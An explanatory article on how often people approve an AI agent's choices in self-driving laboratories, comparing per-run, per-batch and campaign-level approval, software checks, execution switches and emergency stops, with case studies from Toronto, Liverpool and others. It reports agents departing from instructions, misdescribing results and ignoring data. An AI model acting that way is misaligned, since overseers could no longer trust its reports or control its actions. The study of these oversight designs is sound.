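# Approving each experiment or the whole campaign when an AI agent optimizes reactions and assays in a loop

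## What is a campaign, and at what points can a person approve it?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the results inform the next choice. Chemists use these laboratories to find the temperature, concentrations and catalyst that give the most product from a reaction. Biologists use them to tune assays, which are standardized tests that measure, for example, how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that used the results of one round of tests to pick the next. Traditionally, a statistical optimizer chooses the experiments. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have begun to make some or all of these choices, and a laboratory that allows this has to decide who approves them and how often.

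A run is one experiment at one set of conditions, such as one reaction in one vial. A batch is a group of runs that the software proposes together and the machines carry out together. A campaign is the whole series of runs that serves one stated objective. According to the *Campaigns* guide for BayBE, a software package for planning experiments, a user has to supply at least an objective and a search space to create a campaign. The search space is all the combinations of settings from which the software may choose.

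### The closed loop

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a deliberately small example. Their robot mixes water with red, yellow and blue food coloring and tries to match a target mixture, judged by how much light the liquid absorbs at three wavelengths. One lap of the loop goes like this:

1. Propose: the software names four volumes that add up to 250 microliters.
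2. Check: a rule or a person confirms that the laboratory can and may run the proposal. With food coloring there is little to check. For the statistical optimizer, the researchers let the software choose only the three dyes and topped up with water, so a wrong total could not arise.
3. Execute: the robot takes a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the liquids into one well of a plate and mixes them.
4. Measure: a plate reader records the absorbance.
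5. Update: the software adds the result to its history, and goes back to step 1.

The goal of the campaign is to find the volumes x that minimize ‖S(x) − y‖, where y is the target and S(x) is what the reader measures after the robot has mixed x. The software has no formula for S, so the only way to learn S(x) is to do the run, which is why the number of runs matters so much. Each campaign took 48 runs and about four hours, or five minutes per run, and nobody intervened.

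Chemists call this loop the design-make-test-analyze cycle. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* that robots now do much of the making and testing, but the step from analysis back to design still needs a human in every cycle. An agent takes over that step, which is also where a person would naturally review the work.

### How Bayesian optimization picks the next run

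Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions and uncertainty to pick the next run. The procedure, as described in *Bayesian optimization for chemical reactions* (Desimpel, Dorbec and colleagues, 2026), starts with initial data, such as random runs, a planned grid or old records. The software then fits a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real reaction that is quick to compute. In chemistry this is nearly always a Gaussian process, which in effect assumes that similar settings give similar results. Its predictions become less certain the further the settings are from those the laboratory has tried.

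A second formula, the acquisition function, combines prediction and uncertainty into a score for every possible run. A common one is expected improvement, E[max(0, f(x) − f*)], where f(x) is the unknown result at settings x and f* is the best result so far. Suppose the best yield so far is 71%. The model predicts 70% for run A, give or take 2 points, and 66% for run B, give or take 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, A has an expected improvement of about 0.4 points and B about 2.0. The optimizer picks B despite its lower prediction, because B could beat 71% by a larger margin. A reviewer who does not know this may take the proposal for a mistake.

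The loop then repeats until it has used up its runs, passed a target, or shrunk the model's uncertainty below a set value.

Approval is a little more complicated when experiments come in batches. BayBE's recommender normally chooses the experiments in a batch jointly, so a larger batch can include more risky ones, and BayBE's guide strongly discourages running only part of a batch. If a reviewer removes three risky experiments from a batch of ten, the software might never have proposed the remaining seven as a batch. Rejecting the whole batch and requesting a new one of seven would be cleaner. The guide also advises that, for a fixed number of experiments, running them one at a time gives better results on average, because each choice can use all the earlier results.

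### The two jobs a language model can do

In the first arrangement, the language model picks the conditions itself. Qin and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 this way in three of their six campaigns. They hid that the problem was about color, so that the model could not use what it knew about dyes, and let it run Python code before each choice. It started every campaign with an equal mix of the four liquids, then tried each liquid alone, then fitted curves and refined its choices. It matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 runs. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 runs for the first two and did not match the third within 48. The result shows that the arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because each method had only one campaign per target, all the campaigns used food coloring, and the optimizer's first 12 runs were random mixtures by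 design.

In the second arrangement, the language model sets up and supervises a separate optimizer. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a chemist's request into a search space and a program. The program runs the repetitive loop with a Bayesian optimizer, and the agent intervenes when something needs interpretation or repair. In one five-day campaign on a flow reactor, this system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments.

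An optimizer and a language model can share the job of choosing experiments. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a system that switches between letting the optimizer choose, letting the language model choose, and having the language model pick from the optimizer's shortlist. On a simulated ten-ingredient catalyst problem, the hybrids averaged between 20.2 and 25.3 micromoles of hydrogen per hour after 150 experiments, compared with 11.6 for plain Bayesian optimization. Some of that advantage came from what the language model read, which in some runs included the group's own earlier paper on the same catalyst.

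A reviewer can inspect a separate optimizer's program and scoring rule before the first run. A language model that picks each run makes a new decision every time and leaves at most a written rationale, so the reviewer has less to read beforehand. It is also unclear how much such a model uses the data. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the measured results left the agents' performance essentially unchanged, which suggests that the agents were relying on what they had learned in training. The agent in the dye experiment had no such knowledge to rely on.

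### Where a person can say yes or no

The finest level of approval is the single instrument command. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, though it does not require any particular design. If the dye robot needed approval for every command, with a tip, four liquids, a mixing step and a reading for each well, a person would face over 300 prompts in four hours. Laboratories that approve at this level tend to review only some commands. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026), which concerns a physics apparatus that traps ions (charged atoms), the operator approves only the few actions with irreversible consequences, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which loses every ion.

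The next option is per-run approval, in which a person must accept each proposed run before it starts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) offers a close parallel from scientific computing. Its agents can read logs freely, but the user must confirm every workflow submission, even if they have switched off confirmation for routine commands.

A person can also approve experiments one batch at a time. When Möller and colleagues had their agent look for a mixture of ethanol and detergent that forms droplets of a certain shape, they told it to work in small steps and get explicit approval for each.

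The coarsest level is campaign-level approval. A person approves the objective, search space, methods, materials and number of runs once, and runs within those limits start without further sign-off. Liu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, built their system around a single approval of this kind. In *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning*, a study of how biological molecules separate into droplets, people only define the initial search space.

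A laboratory can combine levels of approval. On RoboChem-Flex, the flow reactor platform that Möller and colleagues used, a technician has to certify the physical layout of the vials before any chemistry begins, whether or not anyone approves the individual runs afterwards. The hardware doesn't determine that choice, since it supports both fully closed-loop and human-in-the-loop optimization, according to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025).

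A person can work in a campaign's loop without approving its experiments. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) classifies laboratories by where a human has to step in. In a "piecewise" laboratory, a person carries settings from the software to the machine and results back again, which gives them a chance to weed out errors. In a "semi-closed-loop" laboratory, the software and the machine communicate directly, but a person may have to take measurements or reset the equipment, work that can keep them in the loop all day without requiring their approval for anything.

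### Approval, monitoring and the emergency stop

If the person overseeing a campaign is asleep, a run that needs prior approval waits for them, whereas a run that is only monitored starts anyway and they read about it in the morning. An emergency stop prevents further actions, but only if somebody or something triggers it, and it cannot take back a reagent that is already in the vial. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the user as approver, whom the agent asks about consequential actions, and the user as observer, who has activity logs and an off switch.

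This distinction helps determine a system's autonomy level in *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in chemistry. L1 agents assist or follow a fixed workflow, L2 agents adapt their own computations, L3 agents complete a physical experiment and use its feedback, and L4 agents would set their own research agenda. An agent reaches a level only if it closes the corresponding loop without any mandatory human gate, defined as "an intervention without which the ordinary workflow cannot continue". Required approval before routine physical execution counts as a gate, but monitoring, emergency stops and setting the initial constraints do not. The survey rates AutoLabs at L2 because a human must verify the instructions it writes and corrects for a liquid-handling robot before they are executed.

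By that wording, a system with campaign-level approval can still reach L3, because a person approves the limits before the loop starts. Per-run and per-batch approval both cap a system at L2, because the definition depends only on whether there are any gates. To tell such systems apart, Li and colleagues suggest also reporting the number of mandatory gates divided by the number of consequential decisions. They treat safety as a separate measurement, so a higher level does not show that a system behaves well.

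Other scales draw the boundaries differently. A 2025 policy review, *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, reserves the term "self-driving" for laboratories that need people only for anomalies, which would exclude any laboratory where a person approves each run. Volk and Abolhasani define it more broadly and include even piecewise laboratories.

### An example: 60 runs of one reaction

In a hypothetical campaign, a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction in a closed vessel. The agent may vary the temperature, the concentration and four other settings. It has 60 runs of one hour each, so the campaign lasts two and a half days if the equipment is never idle.

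Under per-run approval, the reviewer sees one row of settings at a time. The software can add its predicted yield and the uncertainty:

| Run | Temperature | Concentration | Catalyst | Second reagent | Water | Stirring | Predicted yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 78 °C | 1.6 mol/L | 2.0 mol% | 1.3 equivalents | 1% | 500 rpm | 71 ± 6% |

Under campaign-level approval, the reviewer sees a table of ranges, once:

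| Item | Approved limits |
|---|---|
| Objective | Highest yield |
| Temperature | 40 to 90 °C |
| Concentration | 0.5 to 2.0 mol/L |
| Catalyst | 0.5 to 5 mol% |
| Second reagent | 1.0 to 2.0 equivalents |
| Water | 0 to 5% by volume |
| Stirring | 200 to 800 rpm |
| Number of runs | 60, one hour each |

Approving this campaign run by run takes 60 decisions. If the laboratory had ten vessels and worked in batches of ten, approving it batch by batch would take six. Approving the whole campaign at once takes one. If each choice of run counts as one consequential decision, the ratio that Li and colleagues propose is 1 for run-by-run approval, 0.1 for batch approval and 0 for campaign approval, because the single campaign approval falls outside the loop.

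A chemist can picture the mixture in the row at 78 °C and judge whether it is sensible, but needs the previous 22 rows to see where the campaign is heading. The ranges are easy to check one by one but hard to picture together. With only ten values per setting, the six ranges allow a million combinations. The agent will try 60 of them, or 0.006%, and the reviewer approves the whole million without knowing which 60 it will try. The million include 90 °C at 2.0 mol/L, the hottest and most concentrated mixture the table permits, although no line of the table shows those two numbers together.

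## How does a single approval cover a whole campaign in a working laboratory?

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues described a University of Toronto laboratory whose software enforces campaign-level approval. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, operates a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument. The instrument takes a tiny amount of liquid from a sample, separates the substances in it and weighs their molecules. From this a chemist can work out what a reaction has made and roughly how much. The agent chooses which sample to inject next, and each injection is one run.

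The samples came from a comparison of oxidants, reagents that here join two molecules of p-toluidine to make a dye. Twenty-four wells of a plate held reactions testing six oxidant systems at four loadings each, and four more held controls. The agent had proposed a layout for a researcher to correct and confirm. People then pipetted the reagents by hand, shook the plate for 16 hours, stopped the reactions and filtered every well before the plate went into the instrument.

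The approval therefore covered only measurements of finished reactions, which makes mistakes much less serious. Each injection uses 0.2 microliters from a well that holds more than a milliliter. If the agent samples the wrong well, it can sample the right one next.

### The approval card

Before a campaign, the researcher registers the plate, which creates a record of what each well contains and where it sits. The software will never inject an unregistered well. The researcher then tells the agent what they want to know, and the agent drafts a plan. When the agent tries to start the campaign, a card with the plan and two buttons, Approve and Deny, appears in the conversation. The plan fixes six things:

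| Item | In the oxidant campaign |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the loading of each oxidant that makes the most product, and rank the oxidants |
| Metric | The product's signal divided by that of a reference substance added to every well |
| Instrument method | One seven-minute separation |
| Injection volume | 0.2 microliters |
| Number of injections | 20 at first |
| Allowed wells | Wells on the registered plate |

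The method is locked because signals from different methods are not comparable. The software also checks the method against the instrument's requirements before showing the card, so the researcher doesn't have to judge whether the instrument can run it.

If the researcher clicks Deny, the plan stays a draft, and the agent can revise it and ask again. If they click Approve, the software stores the plan and compares every later submission with it instead of asking a person.

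Software can check a well, a method or a count against a stored plan, but it has no simple rule for deciding whether a given injection serves the objective, which is a piece of text. The agent writes that text based on the researcher's message, so the researcher is approving a paraphrase of their own request, which is worth reading closely.

The card contains no rule for choosing the next well either, since the language model picks each one from the objective, the results so far and the number of injections left. But there were only 28 wells, all filled by people in the laboratory, so the possible injections could be looked at in full, unlike the million combinations in the 60-run example.

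*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs explicit approval for every operation that changes anything, but not for operations that only read data. One of the operations it can submit is an entire optimization campaign, so a single approval could cover many runs, as under the Toronto rule, even though this rule sounds much stricter. How much an approval covers depends on how much the laboratory includes in one action. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated their agent only in simulated laboratories.

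### One request on its way to the instrument

For example, to inject well E4, which contains potassium permanganate at the highest loading, the agent calls a submission tool. The request then passes through three programs before anything moves.

The agent process checks the call first. This is the program on the laboratory server that hosts the language model and gives it its tools. It confirms that the campaign is active, that E4 is an allowed well and is not already waiting or running, that injections remain, and that the method is the approved one. It also refuses a call that repeats an earlier one, in case the agent gets stuck in a loop.

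The backend then verifies the sample, creates a measurement record for it and requests a claim on the instrument. The claim works like a booking, and only one session can hold it at a time.

The device service, which runs on the computer next to the instrument, is the last program before the hardware. It enforces the claim, accepts only methods on its own list, limits the queue to 20 runs and checks whether the instrument is ready. The method is checked on two machines, so a fault on the agent's server alone would not let an unapproved method through.

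After the injection, a program called the watcher detects the finished data file, attaches it to the record and posts a message that wakes the agent. Fixed analysis tools extract the peaks, and the language model interprets them. A weak signal from the reference substance suggests that the injection or the sample has failed, so the agent can measure the well again or exclude it with a note. The agent then picks another well, or ends the campaign if it has answered the question. Each turn starts from the stored records rather than the agent's memory, so the loop can resume after a restart.

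The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, has arrived at much the same design. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise developers to build operating limits into the tools rather than rely on the agent to respect them. An agent may adapt "within approved bounds" during an experiment, but its memory of having received approval must never replace the approval record. They also want a mode in which an operator confirms each call that changes an instrument's state. Their advice comes from experience with several instruments, and they did not compare this mode with letting the agent adapt within approved bounds.

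The Toronto checks cover only operations, namely whether a request fits the plan and whether the instrument is free, so a dangerous mixture that met both conditions would pass. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical hazard assessment before a person approves the limits.

### The execution switch and the emergency stop

To start the campaign, the researcher must approve the plan and turn on a switch labeled "Agent execution". The switch controls whether the agent may currently act on its own within the limits set by the card. With the switch off, the agent can still fill in the form for a single injection, but a person has to submit it. A researcher can turn the switch off at any time, and this takes effect before the agent's next action that would change anything.

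The system also has a Stop button, which cancels whatever the agent is doing in its current turn, and an emergency stop. Until a person releases it, the emergency stop withdraws the agent's permission to act, blocks all further submissions and holds back the messages that would wake the agent. Neither control interrupts an injection that is already running. This hardly matters for a seven-minute measurement of a dissolved dye, but it would matter for a reaction that is heating up.

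Nobody pressed either button during the physical campaign. Liu and colleagues have also not tested a campaign that pauses when a predefined warning sign appears, calls a person, and then resumes or aborts as that person decides. These controls may well work, but the campaign provides no evidence either way.

### The physical campaign

The agent made 20 injections under the campaign, and the researchers extended the measurements to all 28 wells and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. During one stretch of 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells, about one every 39 minutes, without receiving a message from a researcher. Under per-run approval, each submission would have waited for a person to approve it.

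There was no second campaign with per-run approval to compare this one with, so any saving is unmeasured. We can't tell how long the submissions would have waited, or whether a reviewer would have refused any of them. People may still have been watching without sending messages, since the interface shows the state of every well and logs every tool call.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main conversation, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

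| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The same call had already been made | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The execution switch was off | 1 | Agent process |
| Another session held the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

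Ten refusals concerned submissions of individual wells, which is quite a lot compared with 20 successful injections. The overall refusal rate is only 2.6% (12 of 465) because the total includes every time the agent loaded a file or looked for a peak.

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent mostly followed its standing instructions to use refusals to correct its actions. When the switch was off, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher to review. When another session held the instrument, it resubmitted the wells one by one.

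Nearly all of these refusals were for duplicates, collisions or a full queue. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded the approved number of injections, and the list shows no attempt to inject a well outside the plan, so the checks that enforce the approved limits had nothing to stop. The campaign is decent evidence that the software can handle an agent's duplicate and conflicting requests on a shared instrument, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if an agent tried to exceed its limits.

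Two wells, B2 and C4, ended the campaign without usable data. The researcher asked the agent to queue both again. Even though a person had made the request, the device service refused B2 because somebody was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. The count of 12 does not include this refusal, which happened later. There is no record of another injection of C4.

### Was the agent's answer right?

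The agent named permanganate as the best oxidant and E4 as the best well. To check this, the researchers reintegrated the peaks with the manufacturer's software, made a pure sample of the dye to confirm that the agent had identified the right substance, and used that sample to calibrate the measurements. E4 ranked first each time, at about 30% of the theoretical yield. Organic chemists also confirmed the agent's reading of the spectra and its list of failed samples.

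In the poorest reactions, the agent noticed an isotope pattern that did not fit the dye. This suggested an impurity under the same peak, so the agent reported those values as upper limits.

The rest of the ranking is less certain. Three of the oxidant systems gave between 7% and 8% of E4's signal in the manufacturer's software, which is too close to rank them. The permanganate wells gave 30%, 78%, 27% and 100% of E4's signal, from the lowest loading to the highest. Because each condition was tested in only one well, there is no way to tell whether the dip at the third loading came from the chemistry or from an error in preparing the well by hand. Injecting samples from the same wells again would not resolve this, and the approved campaign could not prepare new wells.

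### The replay on archived data

The researchers ended up measuring the whole plate, so the physical campaign provides little evidence of how well the agent chooses wells when it can't measure them all. They tested this separately by replaying the data with the same agent, analysis tools and checks, but with a simulator in place of the instrument. Whenever the agent selected a well, the simulator returned the file the real instrument had recorded for it.

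They ran 23 of these simulated campaigns with nine different limits on the number of injections. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified E4 as the best well. For comparison, a random selection of b wells out of 28 includes E4 with probability b/28:

| Injections allowed | Campaigns | Successes | Chance that a random selection includes E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
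| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All 14 campaigns with eight or more injections succeeded. Random selection would have had about a 1 in 6,500 chance of including E4 in all 14, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The agent typically measured E4 at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. The agent's reasoning added 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for limits of 8 to 24 injections.

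Still, a random order is easy to beat, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The plate has an obvious structure, which the prompt described to the agent. Each row holds one oxidant, and the loading rises from left to right. A chemist with no computer might inject the highest loading of each oxidant first, which on this plate would have reached E4 by the sixth injection. This rule looks good partly in hindsight, because the best oxidant happened to work best at its highest loading. The agent also had a reason to use an injection elsewhere, since its prompt included a request to report the reading from one of the control wells. But the replay gives no evidence that the agent beats a sensible fixed schedule, or Bayesian optimization, which the researchers did not test.

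Within limits that a person had set in advance, the agent used its injections sensibly without anyone reviewing each one. It also named a well as the best only after measuring it. This evidence comes from one plate and one language model.

### The number of injections steers the search

In the campaign with 28 injections, the agent had enough to measure every well, and it worked through the plate in order, even though the prompt told it to minimize injections and skip wells whose outcome the data had already settled. It reached E4, the twentieth well in that order, at injection 21. At 15 minutes per injection, that is over five hours into the campaign, compared with under two hours at the agent's usual pace.

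Liu and colleagues interpret this as the agent responding to the number of injections available, picking the informative wells when injections are scarce and measuring every well when they are plentiful. This seems plausible, and the agent's behavior was reasonable, since the prompt also asked for a complete ranking and the order of measurement doesn't change the final table if the agent measures every well. The order does matter to a researcher who wants the best condition early or may need the instrument back before the end. But only one campaign had this limit, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

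In this campaign, a generous limit on the number of injections seems to have worked as an instruction to be thorough. If that holds up, a reviewer filling in the approval card shouldn't set a high limit just because the agent can stop early. Liu and colleagues recommend that an expert choose the number deliberately, and that the objective state whether speed or complete coverage matters more.

### From measurements to new reactions

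The Toronto researchers next want to let the agent choose which reaction to prepare and have an operator or a machine prepare it. They also propose connecting their system to *La Agente Óptima*, the agent that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization, to see whether the same safeguards still work when a decision starts a reaction and not just a measurement.

The flow-reactor campaign that Müller and colleagues ran with that agent illustrates the difference. Each of its 23 valid experiments required a new reaction, at roughly one an hour, and the campaign ran unattended overnight. Before the first run, the operator asked the agent for a sample request to show to a colleague in the laboratory. The sample listed the chemicals, their amounts, the light intensity and the reaction time, but it left out the setting for detecting fluorine on the analytical instrument, which made a different kind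 of measurement by default. The first run failed at the analysis step, and a second run with the same fault was already in the queue by the time the agent stopped the campaign. On the Toronto plate, the agent could have corrected the setting and injected the same well again, but a second attempt in the flow reactor meant making the mixture again from fresh reagents.

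## What does a person catch by reviewing every run?

The operator of the flow reactor could read a full sample request before the first run, but the missing fluorine setting still went unnoticed. Per-run approval offers a similar chance to catch mistakes before every run. How useful this is depends on which mistakes an agent makes and where they become visible.

The most detailed record of such mistakes comes from the University of Liverpool. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (2026), Yeow, Xiao and colleagues let GPT-5.1 design several hundred experiments for a robot, then went through the model's logs and listed its mistakes. The planning software sent new batches to the robot's queue without an approval step, so the list shows which mistakes a reviewer could have noticed, but not whether a tired reviewer on the fifteenth batch would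 have.

### The Liverpool campaign

The goal was to find the mixture that produces the most hydrogen under simulated sunlight. The model could combine 25 ingredients, 13 liquids and 12 powders. The ones that mattered were four kinds of light-absorbing organic particle (nanoCOF1 to nanoCOF4), a platinum solution that speeds up the reaction, ascorbic acid to supply electrons, and a detergent called SDS.

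Before each batch, the model read the results so far, wrote a summary and a few named hypotheses, and proposed 16 recipes. A mobile robot carried the vials between the stations that filled, sealed and lit them, and a gas chromatograph measured the hydrogen. The work had several phases:

| Phase | Batches | Runs | Who chose the recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 | 320 | The model, with 60 minutes of light per run |
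| 2 | 21–23 | 48 | The model, retesting good recipes with 15 minutes of light |
| 3a | Ten more | 160 | A team of four chemists |
| 3b1 | 24–33 | 160 | The model, told when the campaign would end |
| 3b2 | 30–33 again | 64 | The model, restarted from batch 30 with a new prompt |
| 3c | 24–33 again | 160 | The model in a separate run, with people monitoring it |

The total is 912 runs. The chemists in Phase 3a and the model in Phases 3b1 and 3c all started from the same 368 results and had ten batches each.

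### Mistakes that show in the proposal

Yeow and colleagues list eight mistakes in the model's reasoning. They call a mistake major if it affected future experiments and moderate if the model corrected it in the next batch. The last column below is inference, since nobody tested what a reviewer would notice.

| Batch | Mistake | Severity | What a reviewer would have had to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
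| Before 1 | Counted the whole mass of a platinum salt as platinum | Major | The model's calculation |
| 1 | Set out to compare four light absorbers but varied other amounts too | Moderate | The recipes and their stated reason |
| 9 | Said it had not tested changes that it had tested in batch 8 | Moderate | Earlier batches |
| 13 | Repeated batch 12 exactly | Moderate | The recipes and the previous batch |
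| 15 | Described the results as flat where hydrogen had almost halved | Major | The results |
| 29 | Went back to an outdated best recipe | Major | Earlier results |
| 30, restarted | Used an outdated platinum amount, against its own stated reason | Moderate | The recipes and their stated reason |
| 32, restarted | Went back to the outdated platinum amount again | Moderate | Earlier results |

The easiest error to catch was in batch 13, where the model's data-analysis tool had failed and the robot repeated recipes it had just made, using 16 runs. Anyone comparing the new recipes with the previous ones would have noticed the repeats, and a few lines of code would have detected them too.

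But a reviewer can't refuse every repeat. Results from the catalyst mixtures were noisy, so the researchers had instructed the model to repeat some recipes. The chemists also repeated recipes when it was their turn, running most of their first six batches in triplicate and using their final batch only to repeat three recipes. The reviewer has to judge whether a repeat is deliberate, more from the stated reason than from the recipe.

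The stated reason also reveals the mistake in batch 1. The model's stated aim was to compare the four light absorbers. It gave nanoCOF1 and nanoCOF2 the same conditions, but nanoCOF3 got less ascorbic acid, and nanoCOF4 got twice the particle suspension, half the platinum solution and half the ascorbic acid. A chemist who had read the hypothesis could have objected before the robot started. A reviewer who saw only one row at a time, as in the 60-run example, would have had no reason to, because each recipe was reasonable by itself.

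### Mistakes in the calculations and the history

Before the first batch, the model treated all the chloroplatinic acid in the bottle as platinum, and this mistake affected every batch it designed. The bottle held 0.0072 milligrams of chloroplatinic acid per milliliter, but only about 40% of that compound's mass is platinum.

One recipe in batch 1 combined 0.5 milliliters of this solution, containing 0.0036 milligrams of the salt, with 0.25 milliliters of nanoCOF1, containing about 0.017 milligrams of light absorber. On the model's assumption, the platinum comes to 21% of the light absorber's mass, above the 15% recommended in the literature, but it is really about 8%. A reviewer would have seen "0.5 mL" in the platinum column, which looks normal.

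When the researchers restarted the campaign 20 times from scratch, the model attempted a platinum calculation in seven of the restarts and usually made the same mistake. A person checking the arithmetic before batch 1 could have fixed it for the whole campaign. Approving each recipe separately would have taken hundreds of reviews, and the reviewer could have missed the mistake in any of them.

The mistake in batch 29 is harder to spot because the model went back to a recipe that had once been right. The best recipe had used 0.5 milliliters of platinum solution with 60 minutes of light, but 1.25 milliliters with 15 minutes. At batch 29 the model started building on the old recipe again, and the error affected all the remaining batches. Yeow and colleagues attribute the error to the limited amount of text the model can take in at once and another failure of the analysis tool. They went back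 to batch 30 and gave the model a new prompt, but it immediately used the old amount again. It later corrected the amount, then reverted, and every run in the final batch used 0.5 milliliters.

A reviewer would have needed a record of the best results under the current conditions to catch this. They would have needed the same record for batch 15, where the model described small changes to its best recipe as making little difference, although halving the SDS had cut the hydrogen by almost half. A plot of hydrogen against SDS would have shown the error immediately, but the model didn't correct it until batch 19.

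An agent can also propose sensible experiments while ignoring its results altogether. Gupta, Hartford and Liu found this in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* when they shuffled the results given to agents. A reviewer could not detect this from a single proposal, but a laboratory could run the same shuffling test on a copy of the campaign without using any reagents.

The Liverpool model's proposals did change in response to its data. In the 20 restarts from scratch, 2 of 320 proposed recipes combined nanoCOF2 with platinum, ascorbic acid and SDS. When the researchers restarted it 20 times from batch 24 with the accumulated results, 194 of 320 used that combination.

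### Faults that show only in the raw data or at the bench

During Phase 1, the best recipes began producing more hydrogen than the gas chromatograph's detector could measure properly. A person could see this in the chromatogram, where the hydrogen peak split at the top. The model received only the area under each peak, so it couldn't distinguish a saturated reading from a valid high one.

Saturation is most harmful when comparing the best recipes, because it can make a very good one look no better than a good one. The researchers shortened the illumination to 15 minutes, told the model why, and had it use three batches for retesting. They made this change after run 320, although the first visibly split peak came from sample 142, so having people in the laboratory evidently didn't guarantee a quick response.

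Some faults arise after a person has approved the experiment. Over the 912 experiments, the robot dispensed liquids accurately, but 40 of its 143 powder doses were off by at least 0.2 milligrams, the increment between the amounts the model could choose. Those vials did not match the proposed recipe. The software logged the actual amounts and passed them back to the model, which helps more with this kind of error than reviewing the proposal again would.

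The chemists also noticed that adding SDS changed how the mixture behaved. Later measurements showed that the particles had grown from mostly tens of nanometers to around 8 micrometers. The model had no access to this information. The change in behavior and the jump in hydrogen prompted the chemists to try two other detergents in the best recipe from Phase 1. These gave 108 and 99 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, compared with 93 for SDS.

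### When the agent does something other than what it was told

Besides mistakes in the plan, the robot or the measurement, an agent can also depart from a good instruction. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) built an agent, AILA, to operate an atomic force microscope, which maps surfaces by moving a very fine tip across them. AILA writes a short program for each step of a request and runs it on the microscope.

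The researchers gave four models 100 tasks, three times each. GPT-4o did best, completing 65% of the tasks correctly all three times. Counting every attempt separately, it failed in 29% of the 300:

| Type of error (GPT-4o) | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 21.7% |
| Not following instructions | 5.7% |
| Choosing the wrong sub-agent | 1.3% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 0.3% |

Mandal and colleagues call an agent's departures from its instructions "sleepwalking" and regard them as a safety problem. Per-run approval helps only if the reviewer sees what the agent is about to execute. Someone who approves "scan this area" in plain English has not approved the program that moves the tip. Reviewing the program would mean approving individual instrument commands, which requires more prompts.

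In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier step, in which an agent translates a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Their five test experiments ranged in difficulty from a set of eight calibration samples to a timed synthesis spread over several plates. They compared the instructions from 20 versions of the system with correct ones they had written by hand.

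Unlike the Liverpool researchers, they deliberately varied human involvement, testing the system with no human, a non-expert and an expert. That is closer to the experiment one would want, but the person answered the agent's questions and cleared up ambiguities while it wrote one procedure, and no results came back to inform a next run. The study therefore tests how much a collaborator helps, not how much a reviewer catches over a campaign.

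Panapitiya and colleagues put the most emphasis on the model. Better reasoning reduced errors in chemical amounts by over 85% in the complex tasks. Combined with several specialized sub-agents and repeated self-checking, it raised the accuracy of the steps above 0.89, where 1 is perfect. They also had the system check the finished procedure because they found that long conversations with a person could lead the model to stop following its original instructions. More human involvement therefore isn't necessarily safer if it means more conversation with the model.

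### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

GPT-4o's 29% failure rate in the AILA study is a poor guide to what a current model would do, because the models in that study date from 2024. AutoLabs used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are also several generations old. The Liverpool log is more relevant because it used a newer model, GPT-5.1, but that is no longer a leading model.

The droplet campaign that Möller and colleagues ran in small, approved steps is a better guide because it used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The target was a droplet that meets the surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, about as far from the target as the angle can be.

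First, the optimizer suggested 60% ethanol, which the laboratory could not mix from its stock solutions. The program recorded 180° for it, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, two mixtures with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, gave no reading because a light behind the droplet had shifted slightly. The program recorded 180° for those too, which steered the search away from a promising region.

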